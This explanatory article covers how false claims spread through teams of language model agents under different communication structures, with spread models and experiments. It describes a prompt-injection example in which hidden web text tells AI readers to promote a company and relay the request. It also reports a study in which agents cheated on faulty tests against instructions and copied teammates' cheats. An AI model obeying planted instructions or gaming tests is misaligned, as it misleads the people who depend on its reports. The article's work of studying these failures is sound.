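# Communication topology and error cascades in teams of language model agents

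## What are the main ways to connect a team of language model agents?

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. At each turn, the model reads some text and either writes a message or uses a tool, such as a web search or a code editor. The program adds the result to what the model reads at the next turn. Companies now run these agents in teams of two to several hundred, so that one agent can search for information while another calculates or checks. A team's communication topology is the pattern of who receives whose output. It affects reliability because agents reuse one another's messages. A false claim, a bad practice or a planted instruction that enters the team at one point can spread from agent to agent. This spread is called an error cascade.

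### Agents, contexts and arrows

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy (the language model), the tool calls it can make, an internal memory, and a function that chooses the next action based on the history of past actions and observations. The history starts with only the task description. After each action, the agent adds the action and the resulting observation from the environment to its history.

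A model's context is the text it reads before producing an output. It can include instructions, search results, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, defines a team as several instances of a model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. Two agents can therefore run on the same model but work from different information.

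*Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) includes a short demonstration program that shows how a claim passes from one agent's context to another's. The sender calls a messaging tool, and the program puts the text in the recipient's inbox. The next time the recipient uses any tool, the program appends the waiting messages to that tool's result. The recipient therefore reads the sender's claim in the same block of text as, for example, the output of its own search. The message includes the sender's name, but the format doesn't record where the claim came from or whether the sender checked it. The recipient then reasons from the claim as part of its evidence, usually without the document it came from.

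*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a team as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output enters the second agent's context. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) points out that the arrows fix only who may write to whom, while a separate rule determines who actually does so at a given step.

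### Five structures and a control case

Suppose five agents are writing a market report on home batteries. One of them, the researcher, looks up last year's growth in a trade association's table, reads the wrong row, and reports 14% instead of 4%. Both numbers are plausible. What happens next depends on which agents read the 14% and whether any of them can also see the table.

In a chain, each agent passes its output only to the next one. A researcher sends figures to an analyst, who sends a forecast to a writer, who sends a draft to a reviewer, who sends a corrected draft to an editor. That is five agents and four arrows. If the researcher reports annual growth of 14% instead of 4%, the analyst forecasts that the market will nearly double in five years, when the correct rate would have given growth of about a fifth. The reviewer then sees a growth rate and a forecast that agree with each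 other. No later agent has the correct rate unless the researcher sent the source table along or one of them looks it up again.

Chains suit work with fixed stages. Microsoft's Researcher, which compiles reports from the web and a customer's own files, uses a chain of two models. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model writes the report and a Claude model reviews it for structure, completeness and citations before the user sees it. This is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) presented the system on March 30.

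A hierarchy puts an orchestrator or a judge above the other agents to assign work or rule on results. Its simplest form is a star. One orchestrator sends subtasks to four workers and each worker reports back, which makes eight arrows, none of them between workers. An agent with this many connections is called a hub. The researcher's 14% figure now goes only to the orchestrator. If the worker on prices reports weak sales, the orchestrator is well placed to notice the conflict. If it misses the conflict, the figure goes into the final report and perhaps into the next round of instructions, where the other three workers will read it as settled.

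Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this structure for most uses, but warns that the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck for information and that its summaries often lose details. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, uses this structure. Its main agent writes code and sends out subagents to search large codebases or look into separate questions, and each subagent returns a condensed finding. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has built a much larger hierarchy. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planners that create tasks and can start sub-planners, workers that complete tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In an experiment covered by Fortune (2026), hundreds of Cursor's agents worked at the same time to build a web browser from scratch, and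 they wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week.

In a flat group, no agent is in charge and members write to one another directly. If everyone writes to everyone, five agents have twenty one-way links. The researcher's mistaken 14% reaches all four colleagues in a single round. An objection would spread just as quickly, so one agent with the table in its context could correct the whole group in a single round too.

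Claude Code also offers something close to a flat group, but with a lead. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead starts the teammates, assigns tasks and combines the results, while the teammates message each other directly and can claim tasks from a shared list. These teams are experimental and off by default. Anthropic suggests them for reviews, for building separate pieces of a new feature, and for debugging, where teammates test different theories of the same fault in parallel.

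In a debate, all agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In the example, all five agents would look up last year's growth. Suppose the researcher answers 14% and the other four answer 4%. In the second round, each agent sees all five answers. The researcher may recheck the table and find its mistake, or the others may adopt its answer, particularly if it comes with a confident explanation. Researchers have used debate mostly for reasoning and fact-checking. Among documented products, the debugging teams in Claude Code are similar, since Anthropic describes teammates that share findings and challenge them.

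The last structure replaces messages with a blackboard, a shared store that all agents can read and write. AI systems used this idea as early as the 1970s. Once the researcher enters 14% in a common file of facts, every agent that opens the file sees the figure, including one that joins a week later and never had any contact with the researcher. Akhbari represents the blackboard as a pattern of access that shows which agents may post and which may read. If all five may do both, there are twenty possible routes, as in a flat group, but the text remains after the round ends. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* separates this design from a message bus, in which a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribed to its topic. Unlike a bus, a blackboard does not depend on a central router, and Anthropic recommends it for research in which agents build on each other's findings.

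*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini; dated February 5 by Willison, 2026) describes a team that came close to a pure blackboard. Sixteen agents shared a code repository, with no orchestrator or messaging. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, and it kept progress notes for whichever agent came next. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Lin describes a similar design at Cursor, in which agents of equal status shared a coordination file. Cursor replaced this design with its planners and workers because agents held their claims on tasks too long and avoided the difficult ones. The two cases are hard to compare because Carlini's agents could, for a long time, choose from many separate failing tests. When they reached a single large task, building the kernel, they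 also ran into trouble, overwriting one another's fixes.

To tell what the connections contribute, researchers need a control case in which agents work alone and a program combines their answers at the end. With no arrows between the agents, the 14% cannot spread from one to another, but it can still reach the report, depending on how the program combines the answers. If all five agents looked up the growth rate and the program takes the majority answer, it picks 4%. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes independent agents that work on separate subtasks. In that case, the 14% goes straight into the report because no other agent looked up growth. The independent team in *Agents that Matter* (2026) returns the first successful attempt and discards the rest. Microsoft's Researcher also has a mode of this kind, called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude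 agents each write a full report. A summary then lists where the reports agree and diverge, so a human reader would see 14% and 4% side by side.

Real systems mix these forms. Anthropic describes a common hybrid in which an orchestrator runs the overall workflow and a few agents share a store for one part of it.

### Mistakes, agreement and injected instructions

The misread table is an honest mistake. Xie and colleagues split such mistakes into two overlapping types. A factuality error contradicts the outside reference for the task, which here is the true growth rate. A faithfulness error contradicts the material the agent was given or isn't supported by it. The researcher made both errors, because it had the table and misread it. The analyst who built a forecast on 14% made only a factuality error, because 14% was the figure in its evidence. An agent can therefore be faithful to its context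 and still pass on an error.

Their test for whether an agent has adopted a false claim is also stricter than a word search. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. The analyst's forecast counts even if the number 14 never appears in it. A reviewer who quotes the 14% in order to reject it does not count.

Sycophantic agreement looks similar from outside but has a different cause. Suppose the writer had also read the table and noted 4%, but changes its figure to 14% because the researcher insists on it or because three colleagues have already accepted it. The writer has heard no new reason and has given up better evidence than theirs. Sending the table around again may not help the writer, because it has already read the table, though this is a good remedy for the analyst, who never had it.

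In a prompt injection, an adversary outside the team plants an instruction in data that an agent reads, and the agent treats it as a command. For example, the researcher might open a battery maker's web page with hidden text telling AI readers to name that company as market leader and to repeat the request to their colleagues. The researcher can obey without being wrong about the market or deferring to a colleague's opinion. If it repeats the request, the analyst may receive it as a message from a teammate, with no trace of the web page.

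These can be difficult to tell apart after the fact. If a log shows three agents using 14%, they may have lacked the table, or they may have had it and deferred.

### What researchers measure

The most common measure is the drop in task success. Researchers compare a team's normal run with one in which they deliberately insert an error (fault injection). Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, corrupt one agent or its messages and report how many points the team loses on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturb the messages between agents and also calculate a stricter figure, the share of cases that fail with the fault, counting only those that succeeded without it. In some of their workflows, a right answer also counts as a failure if the expected evidence did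 not arrive with it.

Coverage looks inside the team. Xie and colleagues write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ has adopted a given false claim at round $t$, and average over the $n$ agents:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

If three of the five report writers certainly rely on 14% and the other two certainly do not, coverage is 0.6. The team has reached a false consensus once coverage has stayed above a chosen threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds.

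Studies of injected instructions often report the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. That share depends on what the study counts as the result, because making one agent obey is easier than getting the company's name into the finished report.

These measures are not interchangeable. Four of the five agents might hold the wrong growth rate while the report comes out right, because the editor checked the table. If only the editor misreads the growth rate, in the last step, coverage is 0.2 but the report is wrong. In adjacent sentences, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites task success for faulty messages and the share of agents reached for adversarial content in shared files. Such figures can be used to rank structures only if they measure the same thing.

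### The same label for different structures

The vocabulary is not standard, and "hierarchical" is the most confusing term. Huang and colleagues sketch a hierarchy as one agent above two others that write to each other, and they include a two-agent debate with a judge in this class. However, they formally define a hierarchy as a tree without cycles, which strictly speaking would exclude the exchange between the debaters. In the "hierarchical" workflow of Zhou and colleagues, a supervisor delegates to a single worker and gets the worker's evidence back, so the evidence has only one path and there is no second opinion. The two papers' findings on hierarchy can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

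The term "flat" is hardly better. Zhou and colleagues use it for a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, plus a direct branch that carries the worker's evidence past the verifier. These agents are not peers in the usual sense. Huang and colleagues do define a flat system as peers that communicate with one another, but one of their two examples has only two agents. The other is a single model that plays several personas, which is not a team by Anthropic's criterion of separate contexts.

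Surveys add other classification schemes. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies MetaGPT, a simulated software company staffed by agents, as "team", whereas Huang and colleagues call it linear. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts shared stores in a separate class.

| Study | Labels | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | linear, flat, hierarchical | Debate with a judge is "hierarchical" |
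| Zhou and colleagues | sequential, flat, hierarchical | "Flat" is a chain with a bypass; "hierarchical" has one evidence path |
| Yan and colleagues | flat, hierarchical, team, society, hybrid | Debate among peers is "flat" |
| Kim and Liu | independent, centralized, decentralized, hybrid | "Decentralized" includes debate rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | layered, centralized, decentralized, shared message pool | The blackboard is a separate class |
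| Xie and colleagues | star, chain, mesh | Also "centralized", "layered" and "decentralized" |

Much of the confusion arises because one label often covers two design choices. Akhbari separates a team's shape (which arrows exist) from its control (who selects the arrow that carries the next message). Kim and colleagues likewise list topology and orchestration policy as distinct parts of a system. The definitions in *Agents that Matter* show why the distinction is needed. Its decentralized team has arrows in both directions between every pair of agents, which makes twenty arrows for five agents. Its hybrid team has an orchestrator with two-way links to four workers (eight arrows) and two-way links among all the workers (twelve more). The two graphs are identical, and the teams differ only in that one of the hybrid's five agents assigns the work and writes the final answer.

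Debate is also part of the procedure. Five agents can debate as a flat group, where each agent reads what the other four wrote and they settle the growth rate among themselves. They can also debate under a judge who reads both sides and decides, in which case the result depends heavily on whether the judge has seen the trade association's table.

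## How does one agent's error become the team's belief?

One agent's error becomes the team's belief when other agents read it, rely on it and repeat it, so that later agents see it from several teammates. Xie and colleagues describe this process with a small mathematical model, similar to those used for epidemics. The model tracks a single false claim, such as the 14% growth rate, round by round through a team with fixed connections.

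### The spread model

The model represents the connections between agents as an adjacency matrix $A$, where $a_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ reads the output of agent $j$ and $a_{ij} = 0$ if it doesn't. As before, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the false claim at round $t$.

Two numbers describe the agents. The persuasion chance $\beta$ is the probability that one message from a colleague who holds the claim leads the reader to adopt it in the next round. The correction rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent who holds the claim drops it within a round for any reason, including forgetting, rechecking and outside verification.

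In each round, every colleague whose output an agent reads gets one attempt to persuade it. Colleague $j$ holds the claim with probability $s_j(t)$, so its attempt succeeds with probability $\beta s_j(t)$ and fails with probability $1 - \beta s_j(t)$. The model treats the attempts as independent. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of the separate failure chances, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

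$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents that agent $i$ reads.

An agent can hold the claim in the next round for two reasons. Either it already held the claim and didn't drop it, or it didn't hold the claim and a colleague persuaded it:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr) f_i(t)$$

Coverage $S(t)$ is the team average of these probabilities, so it describes the average outcome over many runs. In any single run, the analyst either uses the 14% or doesn't.

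### Five agents and one wrong number

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta = 0.37$ for a flat group. If the five report writers form such a group with the same $\beta$, an agent that reads one colleague with the wrong growth rate adopts that rate with probability 0.37. With two such colleagues the probability is $1 - 0.63^2 = 0.60$, and with four it is $1 - 0.63^4 = 0.84$. Each further colleague adds less, from 37 percentage points for the first to 23 for the second and 9 for the fourth.

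Now suppose that only the researcher holds the 14% at the start and $\delta = 0.025$, which is also their estimate. Coverage begins at 0.20 and rises to 0.49 after one round, 0.78 after two and 0.92 after three.

In a one-way chain with the same two numbers, coverage after three rounds is only 0.40. The researcher has just one reader, and the editor is four arrows away, so the researcher's figure can't reach the editor in three rounds.

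### When does a single error start to grow?

While few agents hold the claim, an agent rarely hears it from two colleagues in the same round. The product formula then comes close to a plain sum, $f_i(t) \approx \beta \sum_j a_{ij} s_j(t)$. With the five probabilities in a list $\mathbf{s}(t)$, the whole model becomes

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged.

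How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of $A$, written $\rho(A)$. Imagine that the agents send something along every arrow, add up what they receive, send that on, and continue. The spectral radius is the factor by which the amount in the team multiplies per pass in the long run. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$.) The claim's growth factor per round is then $(1-\delta) + \beta\rho(A)$. This is above 1 when

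$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta$$

The spectral radius is easy to work out for the three basic structures with five agents:

- **Flat group:** Each agent reads the other four. If all five hold an amount $x$, each receives $4x$, so $\rho = 4$.
- **Two-way star:** Let the hub hold $h$ and each of the four workers hold $w$. After one pass the hub has $4w$ and each worker has $h$. Both amounts grow by the same factor $\lambda$ if $4w = \lambda h$ and $h = \lambda w$. This gives $\lambda^2 = 4$, so $\rho = 2$.
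- **One-way chain:** After four passes, whatever the researcher sent has reached the editor, and a fifth pass carries it nowhere. Nothing ever comes back, so $\rho = 0$.

In the flat group above, the growth factor is $0.975 + 0.37 \times 4 = 2.455$, which accounts for the rise from 0.20 to 0.49 in the first step. Growth then slows because fewer agents remain to persuade.

The spectral radius depends on a network's loops, which is why the chain's is 0. A single arrow from the reviewer back to the writer would raise it to 1. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, measure the same property in another way. They assign each node a level so that every arrow climbs as close to one level as possible, then average the squared differences from one level. A one-way chain scores 0. A flat group or a two-way star scores 1, because every arrow has a partner in the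 opposite direction. They relate this score to a network's cycles and its spectral radius.

### Does the condition predict which teams fail?

To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random, meaningless codeword and let the team talk for five rounds. They counted an agent as an adopter once its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials for each structure and then fitted $\beta$ and $\delta$ to the average curve.

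| Structure | $\rho(A)$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Measured coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some return arrows | at least 1 with any return arrow | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Flat group | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The chain fails the condition, since $0.92 \times 0 = 0$ is less than 0.005, so the codeword should eventually fade. It still reached 92% of the agents because the condition describes the long run, and a chain of five agents finishes its work well before then. At a correction rate of 0.005, an agent needs about 140 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the codeword, but the codeword moves down the chain in a few rounds.

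*Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes this effect in other networks, where a disturbance grows for a while before it dies away, although the eigenvalues alone suggest a steady decline. A one-way chain is non-normal in this sense. Designers can therefore use the condition $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$ to check whether an error can reinforce itself through loops, but not to predict how many agents it will reach, which is what matters for a report that passes through the team once.

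The condition does little to distinguish between structures that do have loops. The star passes with 1.34 against a threshold of 0, and the flat group with 1.48 against 0.025. With a correction rate that low, a flat group of five would pass even if one message persuaded its reader less than 1% of the time. The codeword may partly explain this, because agents have no reason to reject a meaningless string. But a separate fit on two software frameworks without defences gave similar results at higher correction rates. A star built in LangGraph had $\delta = 0.08$, and a flat group built in AutoGen had $\delta = 0.10$. The star exceeded its threshold by slightly less than the flat group did (0.65 compared with 0.68) but ended with slightly higher coverage (0.80 compared with 0.76).

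Another doubt comes from the fitted persuasion chance $\beta$, which falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the flat group. In the model, $\beta$ describes the agents and $A$ describes the structure, so $\beta$ should stay about the same when only the arrows change. One plausible reason for the drop is that an agent in a chain reads a single message and passes on most of it, while an agent in a flat group condenses four messages and leaves more out. If so, $\beta$ partly reflects the structure.

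The close fits are also weaker evidence than they look. Each fit adjusted two numbers to match four points on a curve, and it started every agent at the same probability, regardless of where the codeword had entered. The model's error was larger on logs of real injection attacks, typically about 17 percentage points. Fitting two frameworks with the same star structure to those logs also required different persuasion chances, 0.22 and 0.47. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

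### How coverage grew in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues' measurements of working teams don't depend on the model. They ran six open-source frameworks on ordinary tasks and planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source's migration in the standing instructions of the agent that first receives the team's work. After each message, they counted how many agents had relied on the notice.

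Coverage grew differently in each structure. In the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), it rose in steps as each agent took its turn. In the stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice and sent it to the workers. LangGraph reached high coverage by the second message. In the flat groups (AutoGen and CAMEL), where everyone reads the same conversation, the notice had spread by the third message.

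These speeds are hard to compare directly, because the flat groups had three agents and the other teams had four. In a flat group, each agent can speak once in three messages, so the curves mean that nearly every agent repeated the notice the first time it spoke. A chain of four needs at least four messages for each agent to speak once and repeat the notice.

The frameworks differed much less in how far the notice finally spread than in how fast it spread. In five of the six, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it, with large differences between runs. The teams' reviewers or quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop the spread. The LangChain reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, so it had nothing independent to check the notice against. These runs all started from one entry point, and the starting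 agent matters a great deal in a star, where an error at a worker often stays there.

### Old errors spread, new errors add up

In all these tests, researchers planted one error and tracked how it spread. Agents also make new mistakes as they work, and a chain can be the worst structure for those mistakes even though it has the lowest spectral radius.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, wanted a number that designers could calculate from the arrows before running a team. They first rescale each agent's incoming arrows so that they sum to 1, which gives a matrix $P$. They then add up influence along paths of every length and discount the longer ones:

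$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

The spectral radius of $M$ is 1 for a chain and 10 for both a star and a flat group, so on a simple reading, errors should grow least in the chain.

Parks and Alharthi had each team update a three-field record 12 times under fixed rules. In the chain, a different agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge decided. In the flat group, four agents proposed, read one another's proposals, revised and voted. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Over 100 trials, the summed distance from the correct value averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,241 in the flat group and 1,184 in the star. Parks and Alharthi report a perfect reverse ranking between spectral radius and error, but the star and the flat group tie on spectral radius, so the result amounts to the chain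 doing worse than both.

They attribute the chain's larger error to a lack of averaging. A chain never compares two answers to the same question, so it passes on every agent's error in full. If those errors are random and independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ proposals has an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging four proposals should therefore halve the error, which would make the chain's error twice as large as that of the other teams. It was actually 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the flat group's.

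The benefit depends on the agents making different mistakes. If their slips have a correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1 + (k-1)c\bigr]$$

At $c = 1$ this equals $\sigma^2$, so the extra agents add nothing. Four copies of a model that all misread the same row of the trade association's table would be no better than one. The correlation was low in this task. Applying the formula to the star's result gives about 0.09, while Parks and Alharthi put it at 0.06 or less.

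Some of the improvement may come from extra work rather than averaging. The chain used 12 model calls per trial, the star 60 and the flat group 96, and the judge could recalculate the answer itself. Averaging also doesn't protect a star from errors if each worker gets a different part of the market report.

Parks and Alharthi had more success with the condition number of $M$, which measures how strongly a matrix can magnify a small change in its input. It is 10 for the chain, 13 for the flat group and 29 for the star. When they shifted the starting value by 15, the final values moved by an average of 238, 247 and 444 respectively, which is the same ranking. The star is clearly more sensitive than the other two, but the gap between the chain and the flat group is too small to mean much because results varied widely between trials.

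### How many connections should a team have?

Extra connections give an agent more answers to compare, but also give false claims more routes to reach it. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) combine both effects in one calculation and ask whether any structure can give agents enough answers to compare while limiting the spread of false claims.

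In one model of reliability, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, which are all assumed to be independent. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent with four neighbours is right 76% of the time. An agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90%.

For contagion, they use a finer model than Xie and colleagues. An agent can have received the claim without using it, can be passing it on, or can have explicitly rejected it. In the simplest version, an error tends to spread when

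$$R = q\,\tau\,\rho(A) > 1$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and $\tau$ is the total exposure that one sender delivers over one connection before correcting itself. If every agent has $k$ neighbours, $\rho(A) = k$.

Niu and colleagues consider a team of 32 agents with $\tau = 0.12$. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, $R$ stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours per agent, and any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If they adopt two thirds, the limit falls to 12 neighbours and no structure meets both, so the designer has to make the agents harder to persuade or quicker to correct themselves.

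In random simulations, the risk rose gradually with the number of neighbours, with no sharp boundary. At the lower adoption rate, the false claim reached at least seven agents in 5% of runs with 16 neighbours and 20% of runs with 30.

The trade-off disappears from the threshold if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers. Every added reader then weakens the existing connections, and $R$ is the same for every structure, although the chance of a large outbreak in the simulations still varied somewhat. It is not yet clear which assumption suits language model agents, but the codeword experiment gives some evidence that connections weaken as readers are added. Between the star and the flat group, the spectral radius doubles but the fitted $\beta$ falls by almost half, so their product hardly changes.

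Niu and colleagues also ran teams of six grok-4.3 agents with two, four or five neighbours each. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 direct neighbours adopted the planted error, a third of those who saw it in each case. However, the prompts stated each source's reliability, and in all 420 decisions the agents followed the more reliable source, or answered that they were unsure when two sources tied. Two of the six agents always had a less reliable source than the planted error, so a third was the expected share. The experiment confirms that more agents adopt an error when more of them see it, but it can't show how easily an agent would accept a colleague's mistake without reliability labels.

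### What independent attempts leave out

The product formula assumes that each message is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. In experiments on single agents, repeated exposure sometimes has less effect than the formula predicts and sometimes more.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. With the model gpt-5.6-terra, 17% cheated when the record held no accepted cheats, 58% when it held one and 68% when it held three. If each example had the same independent chance of persuading an agent to cheat, three examples would have raised the rate to about 89%. The rate was probably lower because an agent with grounds to refuse the first example has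 the same grounds to refuse the next two.

The models also differed far too much for one shared $\beta$ to fit them all. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents can become much more likely to accept a factual claim once enough of their peers have accepted it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small open models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a forecast for the next day's temperature in Boston. As that number grew, the models' likelihood of accepting the forecast followed an S-shaped curve, rising little at first and then steeply. Mistral-7B needed about two endorsements to have an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast, five for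 a borderline one and ten for an implausible one. The source of the endorsements also mattered. For Qwen2.5-3B, three experts had the same effect on a plausible forecast as nine or ten unreliable peers.

In the product formula, the first colleague always adds the most, so the formula can't produce an S-shape. With a threshold, the researcher's 14% might convince nobody on its own and die out, even in a flat group that easily satisfies $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. If three agents misread the table in the same way, they might convince the other two at once. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found the same kind of curve in older commercial models, with very different thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while a dissenting minority was enough for ChatGPT-4o-mini.

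A threshold can change which structure is riskier. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents on networks with the same number of connections. A borderline claim reached 67% of agents on a ring, where an agent's neighbours are also connected to one another, and 43% on a randomly rewired network. Under the growth condition, the claim should spread less easily on the ring, which has the lowest spectral radius possible for that number of connections. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, spread was greater on the random structure (34% against 26%), but that experiment had little power to detect a difference.

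Team size also matters, and neither a fixed chance per message nor a fixed share of colleagues captures its effect. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small Mistral model whether it would share a political post. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared the post, the model said yes at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it said yes between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts of how far posts spread were wrong when they used an average response curve for all agents, but became accurate once the researchers measured the response separately for each post and each number of contacts.

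The correction rate, like the persuasion chance, is not constant. Banerjee and Moghaddas kept adding agents permanently committed to the claim until the whole population believed it. When they then removed that pressure, everyone still believed it. An agent surrounded by believers therefore rarely drops a claim, but the spread model gives it the same $\delta$ as an agent surrounded by doubters.

The model also assumes that only the error spreads. An agent that rechecks the table stops repeating 14% but doesn't persuade any other agent to stop. In Vaid's teams, by contrast, one warning from an honest agent reduced the number who copied a cheat from 61 of 80 to 12 of 80.

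*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the agents respond to an error instead of using the long-run threshold. It runs each workflow twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and records how much every agent's input and output change. It treats each call to an agent as a separate node, so even a debate becomes a finite set of one-way paths. The predicted effect on the final answer is the sum over all these paths. The method also works for a chain, because the calculation follows the error to the end of the chain and stops.

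Across six kinds of workflow and three Qwen models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the individual agents. The method needs test runs on each workflow, so it can't rank structures from a diagram alone. It predicts how much the final output will change, not the chance that the answer is wrong.

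## How much depends on which agent fails?

In a team with a hub, an error usually does far more damage if it starts at the hub than if it starts at the edge. Suppose the five report writers form a star with the orchestrator at the hub, and the orchestrator has the wrong growth rate of 14%. All four workers can read it in the next round, probably as part of their instructions. If the researcher has the wrong rate instead, the orchestrator has to accept it before it can reach the other workers.

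### The same error at the hub and at a worker

Xie and colleagues planted a false notice with either the coordinator or one worker, such as an engineer or a reviewer, in their two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the notice started at the coordinator, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started at a worker.

The spread model predicts a much smaller gap than the one in the two frameworks, where a worker's error mostly failed to spread. With the values fitted to the five-agent star, an error at the hub reaches 74% coverage after one round and 91% after two. An error at a worker reaches 33% and 65%. It spreads more slowly but still reaches the whole team eventually, because the fitted correction rate is zero.

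One likely reason is that the model gives every arrow the same chance of persuasion. A CrewAI manager sends its workers directives, which they are supposed to follow. The workers send back reports, which the manager combines before issuing the next directive, and a stray notice about a data source can easily be lost at that point.

Some of the protection may also come from workers that contributed little, rather than from a hub that rejected their errors. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor selects it. If the infection rates are shares of agents, as in Xie and colleagues' coverage curves, one affected agent out of four would already be 25%, so rates below that imply that often not even the worker with the notice relied on it.

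### A word game for 10,000 agents

Teams of four are too small to show how the effect depends on the shape of a network. Researchers study this with the naming game, a simple model of how a population settles on a shared word without a leader. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) describes the classic version, in which two random agents meet at each step. One picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and passes it to the other. Many words appear at first, and eventually one displaces the rest. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played the game in a well-mixed population, where any agent can meet any other.

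Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, moved the game onto networks. Their version has only two words, such as "tall" and "short". When two agents meet, each produces one of the words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Agents earn nothing for agreement across the whole population. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including the word that it and its partner produced in each.

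Calling a language model for every meeting would cost too much, so the simulated agents use lookup tables. Flint and colleagues built these tables in earlier work by describing every possible memory to a model and recording how likely it was to choose each word. A meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$ different memories. A simulated agent finds its current memory in the table and draws a word using the recorded probabilities. The tables closely reproduced the behaviour of populations of live models. They come from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and cover eleven word pairs.

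Passaro and colleagues compared four networks, mostly with 10,000 agents:

- **Fully connected:** Any agent can meet any other, as in a well-mixed population.
- **Uneven:** Agents have 8.6 links on average. About half have only four or five, while the top 2.5% have between 36 and 100.
- **Nearly even:** Agents have 4.8 links on average, and few have many more than that.
- **Regular:** Every agent has exactly four links.

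At each step, the simulation picks a random link and the two agents at its ends meet. An agent with 50 links therefore takes part in ten times as many meetings as an agent with five.

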